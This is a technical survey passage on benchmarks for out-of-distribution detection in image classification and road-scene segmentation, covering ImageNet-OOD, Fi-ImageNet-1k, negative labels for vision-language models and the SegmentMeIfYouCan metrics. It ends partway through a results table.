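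Separation is the distance between the average ID and OOD scores, divided by the spread of the scores. With the 13 combined scores on ImageNet-1k, the average length is 1.61 and the average cosine is 0.891, which gives a predicted loss of about 0.18, compared with a measured loss of 0.17. With 13 random directions in the feature space, the length is only 0.55, but the cosine is also lower, at 0.403, so the predicted loss is larger, at 0.33. The measured loss was 0.41. The OOD datasets lie in quite different directions from the ID images, and learning one direction does little to help a detector with the others.

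### What this means for published rankings

The second row of the table shows no inflation on either training set when a single constant is chosen on OpenOOD's validation source, even though that source is also one of the test sets. This supports the way OpenOOD tunes simple post-hoc detectors. However, Lee and Kang tested only one kind of constant, and it brought little benefit over VarRatio, so the result may not hold for detectors with several settings.

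Choosing the same constant on the tested dataset itself inflated the AUROC by 0.5 points on ImageNet-1k and 1.5 points on CIFAR-100. Seven detectors in version 1.5 lie within one point of each other on CIFAR-100's near-OOD sets, so tuning a detector this way could move it from the bottom of that group to the top. Published gains from learned combinations of scores are much less certain, unless the researchers also tested them on a dataset not used in the fitting.

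The same concern applies to classifiers trained on OOD images, which Lee and Kang did not test. In version 1.5, outlier exposure reached 88.3% on CIFAR-100's near-OOD sets, compared with 81.1% for the best post-hoc method. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the training outliers, which come from ImageNet classes and resemble TinyImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets. On the far-OOD sets, outlier exposure reached 81.4%, below RMDS and KNN, which use no extra training images.

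The size of the inflation is less certain than its existence. The preprint is very recent, and the held-out detectors could learn from only four or five other datasets. With the class-ordered distances on ImageNet-1k, inflation fell from 13.7 points with one other dataset to 8.3 with four and was still falling, so a larger and more varied collection might reduce it further. Lee and Kang also used the full SSB-hard and an unfiltered TinyImageNet, so some of their OOD images show known objects.

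The held-out score also matters less to engineers who know which unwanted objects to expect and can train the detector on pictures of them.

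## New objects or new picture style: ImageNet-OOD, full-spectrum tests and Fi-ImageNet-1k

In most of the tests described so far, the ID images come from the same dataset as the training images, so detectors are rarely tested on familiar objects in an unfamiliar style. Such images are common in real use. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of dogs may be given a pencil sketch of one, and researchers disagree about whether the detector should accept it.

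Zhang and colleagues would accept the sketch, like a blurry dog, because they want detectors to agree with human judgment. They also point out that when a detector rejects an image, the system usually withholds its prediction or flags it as unreliable. A detector that rejects sketches therefore makes less use of any ability the classifier has to recognise them.

Averly and Chao (2023) count an image as ID if the classifier labels it correctly and as OOD otherwise, so the same sketch can be ID for one classifier and OOD for another. New objects are always OOD, because no label on the classifier's list fits them. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) call this approach failure detection in *ImageNet-OOD*. The argument for this definition is that researchers have often justified OOD detection as a way to prevent errors, and a mislabelled photograph of a known object is an error too.

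A stricter view, which the 2021 survey of generalized OOD detection considered for medical imaging, is that the detector should reject any image that departs from the training data. A classifier's measured accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on images unlike those in its test set. The ResNet-50 in OpenOOD v1.5, for example, is 76.2% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but only 54.4% accurate when the test also includes corrupted and restyled ones. However, a system this strict also rejects sketches that it would have classified correctly.

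| Image | Accept known objects in any style | Accept if the classifier is right | Reject any departure from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known object, ordinary photograph, right label | accept | accept | accept |
| Known object, ordinary photograph, wrong label | accept | reject | accept |
| Known object, new style, right label | accept | accept | reject |
| Known object, new style, wrong label | accept | reject | reject |
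| New object | reject | reject | reject |

The three views agree on only two of the five kinds of image. The best view for a system depends on what happens to the images it rejects. If they are collected to train on new classes later, the detector should reject only images of new objects. If a person checks every rejected image, it should reject any image the classifier gets wrong, whatever the cause. In a hospital that has just replaced a scanner, the change in the images may itself be a good reason to stop and check.

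### Full-spectrum tests

In a full-spectrum test, a detector scores better if it accepts known objects in any style. OpenOOD v1.5 has two such tests, one for ImageNet-1k and one for its 200-class subset. They use the same OOD images as the ordinary tests but add ID images from sets such as ImageNet-C, which has photographs with blur, noise and other corruptions, and ImageNet-R, which has artistic renditions of ImageNet objects.

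On ImageNet-1k, the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 points. The table gives near-OOD and then far-OOD AUROC, in percent, for three detectors on a ResNet-50. SHE compares an image's features with patterns stored from the training images.

| Detector | Ordinary test | Full-spectrum test |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 / 85.2 | 60.8 / 72.3 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 / 90.3 | 62.7 / 83.5 |
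| SHE | 73.8 / 90.9 | 61.2 / 83.0 |

The MSP had the best near-OOD result of the three in the ordinary test and the worst in the full-spectrum test. MOS, which trains the classifier to use broad groups of classes as well as the classes themselves, had the smallest drop of all the detectors, from 72.9% to 66.2%. Training the classifier on AugMix images raised SHE's near-OOD AUROC from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best full-spectrum near-OOD result, but hardly changed its far-OOD AUROC.

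AUROC counts correctly ordered pairs of ID and OOD images, so its full-spectrum value is a weighted average:

full-spectrum AUROC = w × AUROC with ordinary ID images + (1 − w) × AUROC with restyled ID images

Here w is the share of ordinary photographs among the ID images. If half of the ID images were restyled, the MSP's near-OOD results would imply an AUROC of 45.6% for the restyled images, which is worse than guessing. The size of the drop depends partly on w, which the benchmark's makers set when they decide how many restyled images to include.

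The ResNet-50's accuracy of 54.4% is the main reason to doubt this kind of test. A detector that accepts every known object gets a perfect score, even though the classifier mislabels about 46% of those images. OpenOOD reports accuracy separately, but the detection score doesn't reflect these errors.

### How ImageNet-OOD isolates new objects

A full-spectrum score can be low because a detector overreacts to style or because it is bad at noticing new objects. To test only the response to new objects, Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD. It has 31,807 images from 637 classes by their count, and 31,802 in the version that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested. Other hand-checked sets, such as NINCO (the set that Bitterwolf and colleagues published with their 2023 audit), take images from outside ImageNet, and a detector might react to the change of source. ImageNet-OOD reduces this risk by taking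 all its images from ImageNet-21k. Yang and colleagues selected the classes in four steps:

1. They removed the 1,000 training classes, along with all broader and narrower classes in WordNet. "Frozen dessert" had to go, for example, because it can include pictures of ice cream, a training class.
2. They removed every class of living thing. WordNet sorts organisms both by biology and by everyday categories, and it lacks some of the links between the two. Its "herbivore" class contains pictures of cattle, but WordNet doesn't connect it to the cattle class.
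3. They removed classes that a classifier could reasonably treat as a variety of a known one. A network that only has to distinguish dogs from vehicles may in effect learn to distinguish animals from vehicles, and a cat is then arguably a known category in a new form. They therefore widened each training class up to the level just below an ancestor it shares with another training class, and excluded everything inside.
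4. They spent 20 hours choosing classes by eye and another 6 hours removing mislabelled images. This excluded classes such as viola, which people confuse with violin, and aqualung, because nearly every picture of one shows a scuba diver wearing it.

These rules make the OOD labels more trustworthy but also remove many of the hardest cases. ImageNet-OOD has no unfamiliar animals or plants, and few classes closely related to the training classes.

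Yang and colleagues also checked whether ImageNet-OOD images differ from ImageNet-1k images in an obvious way, by applying seven detectors to five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has no familiar classes, so an AUROC far from 50% must come from simple properties of the images. On ImageNet-OOD, AUROC was close to 50%. By contrast, the detectors rated blurred images from ImageNet-C as OOD, and rated noisy images and artistic renditions as more familiar than ordinary ImageNet photographs. A trained network could still pick up subtler differences between ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-1k, but none as crude as the resizing noise in the early CIFAR tests.

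### Newer detectors against the MSP

Yang and colleagues used the new images to compare how strongly a detector reacts to new objects and to new styles. To account for some images being less like the training set than others, they measured each image's distance to its nearest ImageNet-1k image, using a network trained without labels on a different collection. They then sorted ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-R into 100 groups each by this distance. At the same distance, the energy score, ViM and ReAct detected ImageNet-R's renditions of known objects more readily than ImageNet-OOD's photographs of new objects.

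Yang and colleagues illustrated the problem by zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich. Before the change, MSP and the three newer detectors (energy, ViM and ReAct) all ranked the photograph as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD images. Afterwards, the classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence, and MSP ranked the photograph as more familiar than 95.3% of the OOD images. But its rank fell to 83.7% with the energy score and to about 61% with ViM and ReAct.

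They then compared nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives the average AUROC in percent. In the second column, the ID images are artistic renditions from ImageNet-R instead of ordinary photographs. The last column uses the failure-detection definition, so ImageNet-1k images that the network misclassifies count as OOD, as well as the new objects. Max-Cosine is a version of the highest logit that ignores the length of the feature vector.

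| Detector | ImageNet-R vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-1k vs OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1k vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-1k vs ImageNet-OOD, failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.0 | 84.6 | 79.8 | 86.9 |
| Highest logit | 40.4 | 87.9 | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| Max-Cosine | 36.3 | 85.8 | 80.7 | 84.8 |
| Energy | 38.9 | 87.6 | 79.9 | 83.1 |
| ViM | 35.9 | 88.9 | 79.8 | 82.5 |
| ASH | 46.2 | 90.1 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
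| Mahalanobis | 37.8 | 76.0 | 64.8 | 65.9 |
| ReAct | 35.0 | 82.7 | 63.4 | 65.7 |
| KNN | 36.9 | 76.0 | 59.3 | 55.0 |

ASH beats the MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, whose images come from outside ImageNet, but is slightly worse than the MSP on ImageNet-OOD. No detector beats the MSP by even one point on ImageNet-OOD. All nine detectors score below 50% in the second column, so they usually rate a painting of a known object as more likely to be out-of-distribution than a photograph of an unknown one. A system that receives many sketches and paintings would therefore reject known objects before new ones.

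Yang and colleagues conclude that newer detectors bring no practical benefit over the MSP. Their evidence supports this for the networks they tested, all convolutional and trained on ImageNet-1k. They took each detector's settings from its original paper instead of adjusting them for each network, which may partly explain the low averages for ReAct and KNN.

The highest logit beats the MSP by 0.7 points at finding new objects, yet loses to it by 2.8 points under failure detection, even though new objects count as OOD in both cases. The difference comes from the mislabelled ID images. If a is the classifier's accuracy, then

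AUROC for new objects = a × AUROC with correctly labelled ID images + (1 − a) × AUROC with mislabelled ID images

Suppose a classifier is 75% accurate. One detector has an AUROC of 87% with the correctly classified images and 58% with the misclassified ones, or 79.8% overall. Another has 86.5% and 62.5%, or 80.5% overall. The second scores higher overall because it accepts more of the misclassified images, which failure detection penalises. These figures are invented, but Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in real scores. The MSP and the highest logit ranked the ImageNet-OOD images almost identically, but the highest logit ranked more of the misclassified ImageNet-1k images as familiar.

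### Unlisted objects among the ID images

All these results assume that the ImageNet-1k validation images are ID. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) checked this by relabelling all 50,000 images to create ReImageNet. Seven trained annotators worked through the classes in related groups, with suggestions from an object detector and a vision-language model (a network that matches images with text). They drew a box around each immediately noticeable object from one of these classes. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% (1,886 images) showed no object from any ImageNet-1k class.

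Such images affect FPR@95. A threshold that accepts 95% of 50,000 images permits 2,500 rejections. A detector that correctly rejects unlisted objects among the validation images uses up some of these, and has fewer left for the known objects:

| Share of the 1,886 unlisted images rejected | Rejections left for known objects | Known-object images accepted, of 48,114 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,406 | 95.0% |
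| 35% | 1,840 | 96.2% |
| 100% | 614 | 98.7% |

A detector that rejects all 1,886 must therefore accept almost 99% of the known-object images. This requires a looser threshold, so the detector also accepts more images from the OOD test set. The errors therefore hurt scores most for the detectors that are best at spotting unlisted objects.

Unlisted objects in the validation set also lower AUROC. A detector that ranks every known object above every unlisted one would still score only about 98.1% (100 − 3.8 / 2) if it could not tell the validation set's unlisted objects from those in the OOD set, because about half of those pairs would count as errors.

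The 3.8% figure is provisional. Annotators could mark an image as "Not sure" or as showing none of the ImageNet classes, and a second round of checking was still under way when Volkov and colleagues published their results. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had earlier relabelled 625 classes in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* and found that a similar share of images, 4.3%, had no valid label. They left out most of the wildlife classes, which are the hardest to check.

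Label errors matter even more for failure detection, because they change which predictions count as failures. On the 625 classes, one strong network, EVA-02, was right on 90.1% of the images by the old labels and 90.0% by the new ones, but on only 84.4% by both. So for about 11% of the images, the old and new labels disagree about whether the network was right, which is more than its error rate under either set. Part of the disagreement arises because Kisel and colleagues count every prediction as right when an image has no valid label. Even so, a benchmark that uses the old labels to decide which images a detector should reject will often penalize the detector for correct decisions.

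### Fi-ImageNet-1k

Rozumnyi and colleagues, from the same group as the makers of ReImageNet, turned some of the unlisted images into an OOD test set called Fi-ImageNet-1k. These images had been part of the ID set, so they went through the same collection process as the ID images. At least one person had also checked each image and mistaken it for one of the 1,000 classes.

The starting pool was 2,597 validation images to which ReImageNet's annotators had assigned no class. Of these, they had marked 474 as showing no ImageNet class and 2,123 as uncertain. Rozumnyi and colleagues wanted to keep only images whose true content they could name, so they gave their annotators five kinds of evidence about each one:

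- a description by GPT-5.4, a language model that can also process images
- the results of a reverse image search, which could reveal the original source
- the original ImageNet label
- the ImageNet-1k classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image
- the classes to which ReImageNet's annotators had often moved images with the same original label

Two annotators independently judged every image as OOD, ID or ambiguous. To call an image OOD, an annotator had to name the object and find nothing from any ImageNet-1k class anywhere in the picture. Verdicts were final where the two agreed. A third annotator then joined them to review the remaining images, and any image on which all three could not agree was labelled ambiguous.

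| Verdict | Marked "no ImageNet class" | Marked "uncertain" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD, with a verified name | 205 | 450 | 655 |
| ID, shows a known object | 197 | 765 | 962 |
| Ambiguous | 72 | 908 | 980 |

Even among the images that ReImageNet's annotators had confidently marked as showing no listed class, 42% contained one, which is another reason to treat the 3.8% as provisional.

The final 655 images cover 522 concepts. Slightly more than half are close relatives of the original class, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel or a diesel locomotive labelled as an electric one. The rest are less similar to it, such as a cloudy sky labelled as wool or a hexagonal pattern labelled as honeycomb. Rozumnyi and colleagues removed the 655 OOD images and the 980 ambiguous ones from the ID set, leaving 48,365 images for setting the threshold.

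The table compares Fi-ImageNet-1k with three other sets. Each result uses EVA02-L as the classifier and whichever of 21 detectors did best on that set and metric. ImageNet-1K-OOD, a 2022 sample of ImageNet-21k classes, was the hardest of the older sets. It is a different dataset from ImageNet-OOD.

| OOD set | Images | FPR@95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9 | 96.7 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8 | 96.2 |
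| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 50,000 | 48.2 | 83.3 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0 | 84.2 |

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 30 classifiers, and none had an FPR@95 below 64.4%. The set has only 655 images, but the margin of error for an FPR@95 of 65% is less than 4 points either way, so the set's size doesn't explain the poor results. It is too small to rank the best detectors, though, because for most networks the top two are less than 3 points apart. By AUROC, ImageNet-1K-OOD is slightly harder, but it also contains many known objects. On the 235 of its images that Bitterwolf and colleagues confirmed as OOD, the best AUROC rises to 91.3%.

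The gap between Fi-ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-OOD partly reflects their contents. Animals make up 58% of Fi-ImageNet-1k, while ImageNet-OOD has none and by design excludes close relatives of the training classes. Images that aren't close relatives are also difficult. Eight vision-language models that compared the images with the names of the known classes wrongly accepted, on average, 83.1% of the close relatives and 75.6% of the other images.

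Like ImageNet-O scores, these scores don't estimate how often a detector would fail in ordinary use, because every image in the set fooled a human checker. But choosing images by human mistakes allows a fairer comparison of networks than choosing them by a ResNet-50's mistakes, because it doesn't put any particular network at a disadvantage.

The human mistakes may have affected the training set too. ImageNet's makers collected the training images in much the same way, so it probably also has some tayras labelled as weasels and skies labelled as wool. A network trained on those images could well score similar ones as in-distribution. ReImageNet covers only the validation images, so nobody has yet measured how common these errors are in the training set. They can't be the whole explanation, because vision-language models that never trained on ImageNet labels did even worse than most of the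 classifiers.

Newer detectors also compare better with the MSP on Fi-ImageNet-1k than they did on ImageNet-OOD. Relative Mahalanobis++ is RMDS applied to feature vectors scaled to equal length. Its FPR@95 was lower than the MSP's on all eight main classifiers, and its AUROC was higher on seven of them. The AUROC gain was 2.4 points for ResNet-50 and 9.8 points for EVA02-L. The conclusion that newer detectors add almost nothing to the MSP may therefore hold mainly for older networks trained on ImageNet-1k alone, or for the older detectors that Yang and colleagues tested.

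Other groups could not check these results when the paper appeared in September 2026, because Rozumnyi and colleagues promised to release Fi-ImageNet-1k only after a conference or journal accepted the paper. The ReImageNet labels were already public.

### Vision-language models and negative labels

A vision-language model such as CLIP turns images and pieces of text into vectors of the same kind, so that a picture of a dog lies close to the words "a photo of a dog". To classify an image, it compares the image's vector h with the vector t of each class name:

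a(x, t) = exp(h · t / 0.01)

The predicted class is the one with the highest value. Dividing each value by the sum over all 1,000 names gives softmax probabilities, and a detector such as MSP can use the highest probability as its score. Seven detectors of this general kind did poorly on Fi-ImageNet-1k, where even the best combination of model and detector had an FPR@95 of 71.8%.

Unlike an ordinary classifier, such a model can also compare the image with names that are not on the list. These are called negative labels, and the score becomes the share of the total similarity that falls on the known names:

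s(x) = sum of a over the known names / (sum of a over the known names + sum of a over the negative labels)

Suppose a picture of a tayra has a similarity of 0.28 to "weasel" and much lower similarities to the other known names. If one of the negative labels is "tayra", with a similarity of 0.30, the score is about 1 / (1 + e²), or 0.12, and the detector rejects the image. If the only negative label is "volcano", with a similarity of 0.15, the score is above 0.999 and the detector accepts the image. A negative label helps only if it describes the image at least nearly as well as the known names do.

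The choice of names therefore matters a lot. The table gives the FPR@95 in percent on Fi-ImageNet-1k, first averaged over eight models and then for SigLIP2-g, the model with the best result.

| Negative labels | Average | SigLIP2-g |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 71.8 |
| 5,000 WordNet terms unlike the known classes | 74.6 | 68.9 |
| 500 categories suggested by a language model (EOE) | 70.2 | 64.6 |
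| 20 look-alikes of each known class, suggested by GPT-5.4 | 58.6 | 51.3 |
| Look-alikes and WordNet terms | 58.8 | 51.2 |
| The true names of the 522 concepts | 13.8 | 6.0 |

The WordNet terms help little because the method picks terms far from every known class, while most of the test images show objects close to a known class. They help much more on test sets with more distant objects. Adding them to the look-alikes lowered the average FPR@95 on NINCO from 50.4% to 40.7%.

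The best usable result, 51.2%, is probably somewhat optimistic. Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the number of WordNet terms and the number of look-alikes using results on Fi-ImageNet-1k itself. GPT-5.4 also both described the images for the annotators and suggested the look-alikes. If its descriptions influenced the verified names, its lists may match those names more often than an independent list would. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the look-alikes' 16-point gain over the WordNet terms.

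Rozumnyi and colleagues take the 6.0% as evidence that the model's image features are good enough and only the list of names is lacking. They are right in the sense that SigLIP2-g can usually tell a tayra from a weasel when given both names. But supplying the true names makes the task closer to classification with 1,522 classes than to OOD detection. The result doesn't show that the model would notice an object missing from both lists, and the same is true of the result Fort and colleagues got by giving CLIP the names of the CIFAR-10 classes.

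A longer list does not always help either. Rozumnyi and colleagues merged ten sets of suggestions, giving about 74 look-alikes per class, and the average FPR@95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k rose to 60.9%. One likely reason is that every extra look-alike also resembles some real photographs of the known class. Those photographs then score lower, so the threshold has to be looser to keep accepting 95% of known-class photographs.

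### When the model has already seen the test concepts

Most of these benchmarks count an image as OOD if its class isn't on the classifier's list of classes. A tayra is OOD for an ImageNet-1k classifier because "tayra" isn't on that list, even if the network saw a thousand labelled tayras before its final training. If OOD meant absent from the training data, nothing in ImageNet-OOD would be OOD for EVA02-L, because all 637 ImageNet-OOD classes come from ImageNet-21k, and EVA02-L was trained on labelled ImageNet-21k images.

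A comparison of the two test sets suggests that this kind of pretraining matters. The table gives the best FPR@95 in percent.

| Training besides ImageNet-1k | Networks | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ResNet-50 | 64.1 | 80.2 |
| ImageNet-21k with labels | SwinV2-B, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXtV2-L, EVA02-L | 18.8 to 36.5 | 65.0 to 73.3 |
| Other images without labels | DINOv2-g | 40.7 | 68.7 |
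| Other images without labels | DINOv3-7B | 38.4 | 64.4 |

All five networks trained on ImageNet-21k beat both DINO networks on ImageNet-OOD. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, whose images do not come from the extra ImageNet-21k classes, DINOv3-7B is the best of the eight networks and DINOv2-g beats three of the five. These results suggest that the five networks did better on ImageNet-OOD partly because they had learned its classes. They do not establish this, because the networks also differ in size and design, and the DINO networks do less well on Fi-ImageNet-1k when measured by AUROC.

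ImageNet-21k pretraining also helps on Fi-ImageNet-1k, but less. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested seven pairs of networks. Both networks in a pair had the same design, but one was pretrained on ImageNet-21k and the other was trained only on ImageNet-1k. The pretrained network had the lower FPR@95 in every pair, by 4.7 points on average. Some of the 522 concepts probably have their own class in ImageNet-21k, so part of this gain could also come from pretraining on images of those concepts.

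A definition based on training data is hard to apply to models trained on billions of web images, because nobody can say with confidence which everyday objects are missing from the training data. That data may even include the test photographs, since ImageNet's images came from the web and date from 2012 or earlier.

The definition based on the class list still works for these models and fits many practical uses. An engineer who builds a classifier for 1,000 products on top of a large pretrained network mostly needs it to reject ordinary things that aren't among the products, even if the network has seen those things before. A low FPR@95 on ImageNet-OOD is relevant evidence that it can. The score is much weaker evidence of how the system would treat an object that no one had photographed when the training data were collected. Testing that would require pictures of things that first appeared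 later.

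## SegmentMeIfYouCan and the road-scene benchmarks before it

An out-of-distribution detector for image classification accepts or rejects a whole image. This is of little use in a car, because nearly every street scene shows a familiar road with familiar buildings and vehicles, and the hazard may be a mattress lying in the lane. The detector has to mark the mattress's pixels, so researchers use semantic segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, and give each pixel an anomaly score.

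Many detectors for classifiers carry over easily. A segmentation network computes a full set of logits for each pixel, so the MSP gives pixel i the score

s(i) = 1 − max over k of p_i(k)

where a high value means "anomalous". Evaluation changes more. One image supplies both normal and anomalous examples, about two million in total at 1920 by 1080 pixels, and neighbouring pixels usually share a label. The anomalous ones may make up only a thousandth of the total. Someone also has to outline every unknown object and decide what to do with regions that are neither clearly known nor clearly unknown.

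In most of these benchmarks, an object is "unknown" if it is absent from Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset on which most road-scene segmentation networks are trained. Cityscapes has 19 evaluation classes, including road, building, person, car and bicycle.

### Road-scene datasets from 2016 to 2019

LostAndFound (2016) was the first dataset for segmenting small obstacles on the road. Zhao, Li and Guo (2025), in *From Pixel to Mask*, describe it as 2,104 images from 13 street scenes, with labels only for obstacles and free road. The images were recorded in Germany with the same camera setup as Cityscapes, so there is little covariate shift for a network trained on Cityscapes.

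Chan and colleagues found several faults in LostAndFound. Its labels treat children and bicycles as anomalies, even though Cityscapes covers both and the labels don't treat other people as anomalies. A detector that correctly finds nothing unusual about a child loses points. The images are video frames, and 18 nearly identical ones in the test set come from one sequence, so the set is less varied than its size suggests. It also has few kinds of object. Zhao's survey counts 37 obstacle types in the whole dataset, but Chan and colleagues count only nine in the test images, presumably using broader categories. They created LostAndFound-NoKnown by removing the images with children, bicycles or invalid labels, which left 1,043 of the 1,203 test images and seven object types.

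Fishyscapes (2019) has three parts. FS Static consists of Cityscapes validation images with animals, household items and other objects pasted onto them from Pascal VOC, a collection of ordinary photographs. The objects' size and position are random, except that mammals appear more often in the lower half of the image and birds and airplanes in the upper half. FS Web does the same with objects from the internet. Its makers planned to keep updating it, but Zhao and colleagues report no update after August 2022. FS Lost & Found uses real images from LostAndFound, with fewer repeated frames, no objects from Cityscapes classes, and new labels for the area beside the road.

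Pasting produces many labelled images with little effort, but a pasted object may have an unnatural edge or lighting that makes it easier to detect. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, raise a further problem. Many newer detectors use outlier exposure, and their developers often create the training outliers by pasting objects from another photograph collection into street scenes. FS Static then tests these detectors on images made in much the same way.

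The results in *OoDDINO* (2025) partly support this concern. On the pasted objects of FS Static, PEBAL, a detector trained with outliers, had an AuPRC of 92.1%, compared with 27.4% for the Mahalanobis distance, which needs no outliers. On the real objects of FS Lost & Found, their scores were close, at 58.8% and 56.6%. But SML, which only standardises the highest logit for each class, also fell from 66.7% on the pasted objects to 22.7% on the real ones, so training on pasted objects can't explain every such gap. The real obstacles may be harder for some methods because they are small.

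CAOS (2019), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, includes BDD-Anomaly, a set of photographs from the American driving dataset BDD100K in which motorcycles, bicycles and trains count as anomalies. This is the held-out-class design that Ahmed and Courville had proposed for classifiers. It works only if the network trains without those three classes, which rules out networks trained on the standard Cityscapes classes, since these include all three. Chan and colleagues also found ordinary objects mislabelled as trains and bicycles in BDD-Anomaly. Like Fishyscapes, CAOS adds synthetic images to make up for its few kinds of real anomaly.

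The table uses counts by Chan and colleagues to compare the real-image datasets, including their own two from 2021. The last column gives the chance-level AuPRC, which is the share of evaluated pixels that are anomalous.

| Test set | Images | Scenes | Object types | Separate anomalous regions | AuPRC at chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 1,043 | 12 | 7 | 1,709 | 0.8% |
| FS Lost & Found | 373 | 12 | 7 | 165 in the 100 public images | 0.3% |
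| BDD-Anomaly (CAOS) | 810 | 810 | 3 | 1,231 | 1.0% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 100 | 26 | 262 | 14.4% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 8 | 31 | 388 | 0.3% |

### The two SegmentMeIfYouCan datasets

Chan and colleagues built SegmentMeIfYouCan with two tracks, each with its own dataset. The task in RoadAnomaly21 is to find objects that fit no Cityscapes class, wherever they appear in the image. Its 100 web photographs each show a different scene. In 59 of them the only anomalies are animals, in 23 they are vehicles such as rickshaws, jet skis and carriages, and the rest show other things or a mixture. To make the dataset, Chan and colleagues started with the 60 web images of RoadAnomaly (2019), removed poor images and labelling mistakes, and then added 68 new photographs.

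The task in RoadObstacle21 is to detect anything on the road that a car can't drive over, known or unknown. This avoids arguments about class boundaries, such as whether a van or a rickshaw counts as a car, because either is an obstacle if it stands in the lane. The dataset has 327 images, of which 222 are new and 105 come from earlier work. The new images show stuffed toys, sleighs, tree stumps and similar objects on roads in Switzerland and Germany, at varying distances and on surfaces from gravel to wet asphalt.

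The second track tests less than its definition suggests, because Chan and colleagues chose only obstacles outside the Cityscapes classes. This allows detectors of unknown objects to be evaluated without changes, but a high score doesn't show that a detector would also flag a pedestrian or a parked car.

Both datasets label each pixel as "anomaly" (or "obstacle"), its opposite, or "void", which the evaluation ignores. In RoadAnomaly21, void covers background such as mountains, water and street lights, and cases that are hard to judge. *Segment Me If You Can*, a slide presentation of the benchmark by Chan, Lis and colleagues, gives the example of a horse-drawn carriage. The carriage and horses are anomalous, but the parasols and chair in the background are void, as are the gaps inside the carriage. In RoadObstacle21, everything outside the road is void, which amounts to about 61% of all pixels.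 At least three people reviewed each labelled image.

The void label keeps doubtful cases from distorting the scores, but it also means that neither flagging nor ignoring a parasol affects the result.

SegmentMeIfYouCan's images are public but its test labels are private, so researchers have to submit their detector's output to the benchmark's makers, who calculate the scores. *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) confirms that this was still the only way to get a score on the 100 anomaly images. Among the earlier benchmarks, LostAndFound and CAOS had published all their labels, so developers could tune a method to them. Fishyscapes already kept a private test set.

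RoadAnomaly21's test labels are probably not entirely secret. If 68 of its images were new in 2021, about a third of the test images must come from the older RoadAnomaly set. EPFL, the Swiss university where some of the makers worked, offers that set's labels for download. The newer labels are more detailed, but a developer who tunes a detector on the old set may still be using some of the test images.

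### Scoring pixels

The main pixel metric is AUPR, which segmentation papers call AuPRC, with anomalous pixels as the positive class. It pools the pixels of all images, so larger objects affect the score more. The anomalous regions in RoadAnomaly21 range from 122 to 883,319 pixels, so the largest has about 7,240 times the weight of the smallest.

FPR@95 is a percentage of the normal pixels, which are so numerous that even a small value can mean a large area is wrongly flagged. An average RoadObstacle21 image has about 810,000 pixels of free road and 2,500 pixels of obstacle. The MSP's FPR@95 on this set is 16.6%, or about 135,000 wrongly flagged pixels per image, which is 57 for every obstacle pixel found.

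### Scoring whole regions

A driver cares about every obstacle, including those that cover few pixels. SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore also scores components, which are groups of connected pixels with the same label. Pixels that touch only at a corner count as connected.

The usual measure of overlap between a true region and a predicted one is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels they share divided by the number that either covers. It works badly when objects stand close together. Suppose two objects are each 50 pixels wide and 2 pixels high, with a gap one pixel wide between them, and the detector flags both objects and the gap as one region. That region has 100 + 100 + 2 = 202 pixels. For either object,

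IoU = 100 / 202 = 0.495

so at a threshold of 0.5 the detector would have missed both objects, although it flagged every pixel of each.

SegmentMeIfYouCan uses an adjusted version, sIoU. For a true component k, let P(k) be all predicted components that touch k, and let A(k) be the pixels of all other true components. Then

sIoU(k) = |k ∩ P(k)| / |(k ∪ P(k)) \ A(k)|

Here |·| counts pixels and \ means "leaving out". In the example, the other object's 100 pixels drop out of the denominator:

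sIoU = 100 / (202 − 100) = 0.98

Chan and colleagues justify this by arguing that a car has to detect where the road is blocked but doesn't need to count the objects blocking it. Telling neighbouring unknown objects apart is a separate task, which *OoDIS* (2024) tests.

To find false alarms, the benchmark looks at each predicted component p and computes its positive predictive value (PPV). With K(p) as the true components that p touches,

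PPV(p) = |p ∩ K(p)| / |p|

This is the share of the predicted region that really is anomalous. In the example it is 200 / 202, or 0.99.

A threshold τ turns these values into counts. A true component is a true positive (TP) if its sIoU is above τ, and otherwise a false negative (FN). A predicted component is a false positive (FP) if its PPV is τ or less. The component F1 score is then

F1(τ) = 2·TP / (2·TP + FN + FP)

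and the reported value averages this over eleven thresholds, from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05.

On RoadAnomaly21 at τ = 0.5, for example, the MSP found 29 of the 262 components, missed 233 and produced 714 false regions. Its F1 score is therefore 58 / (58 + 233 + 714), or 5.8%. The false regions lower the score more than the missed components do.

Splitting a prediction into separate patches lowers the score in some cases but not others. If a detector covers 80 pixels of a 100-pixel object with four separate patches of 20, the object's sIoU is 0.8 and each patch has a PPV of 1, so the splitting does not lower the score. Four such patches on an empty road would count as four false positives.

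### The first results

Chan and colleagues tested 11 methods, one of them only on obstacles. The table gives AuPRC, then FPR@95, then average component F1, in percent, for eight of the methods.

| Method | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|
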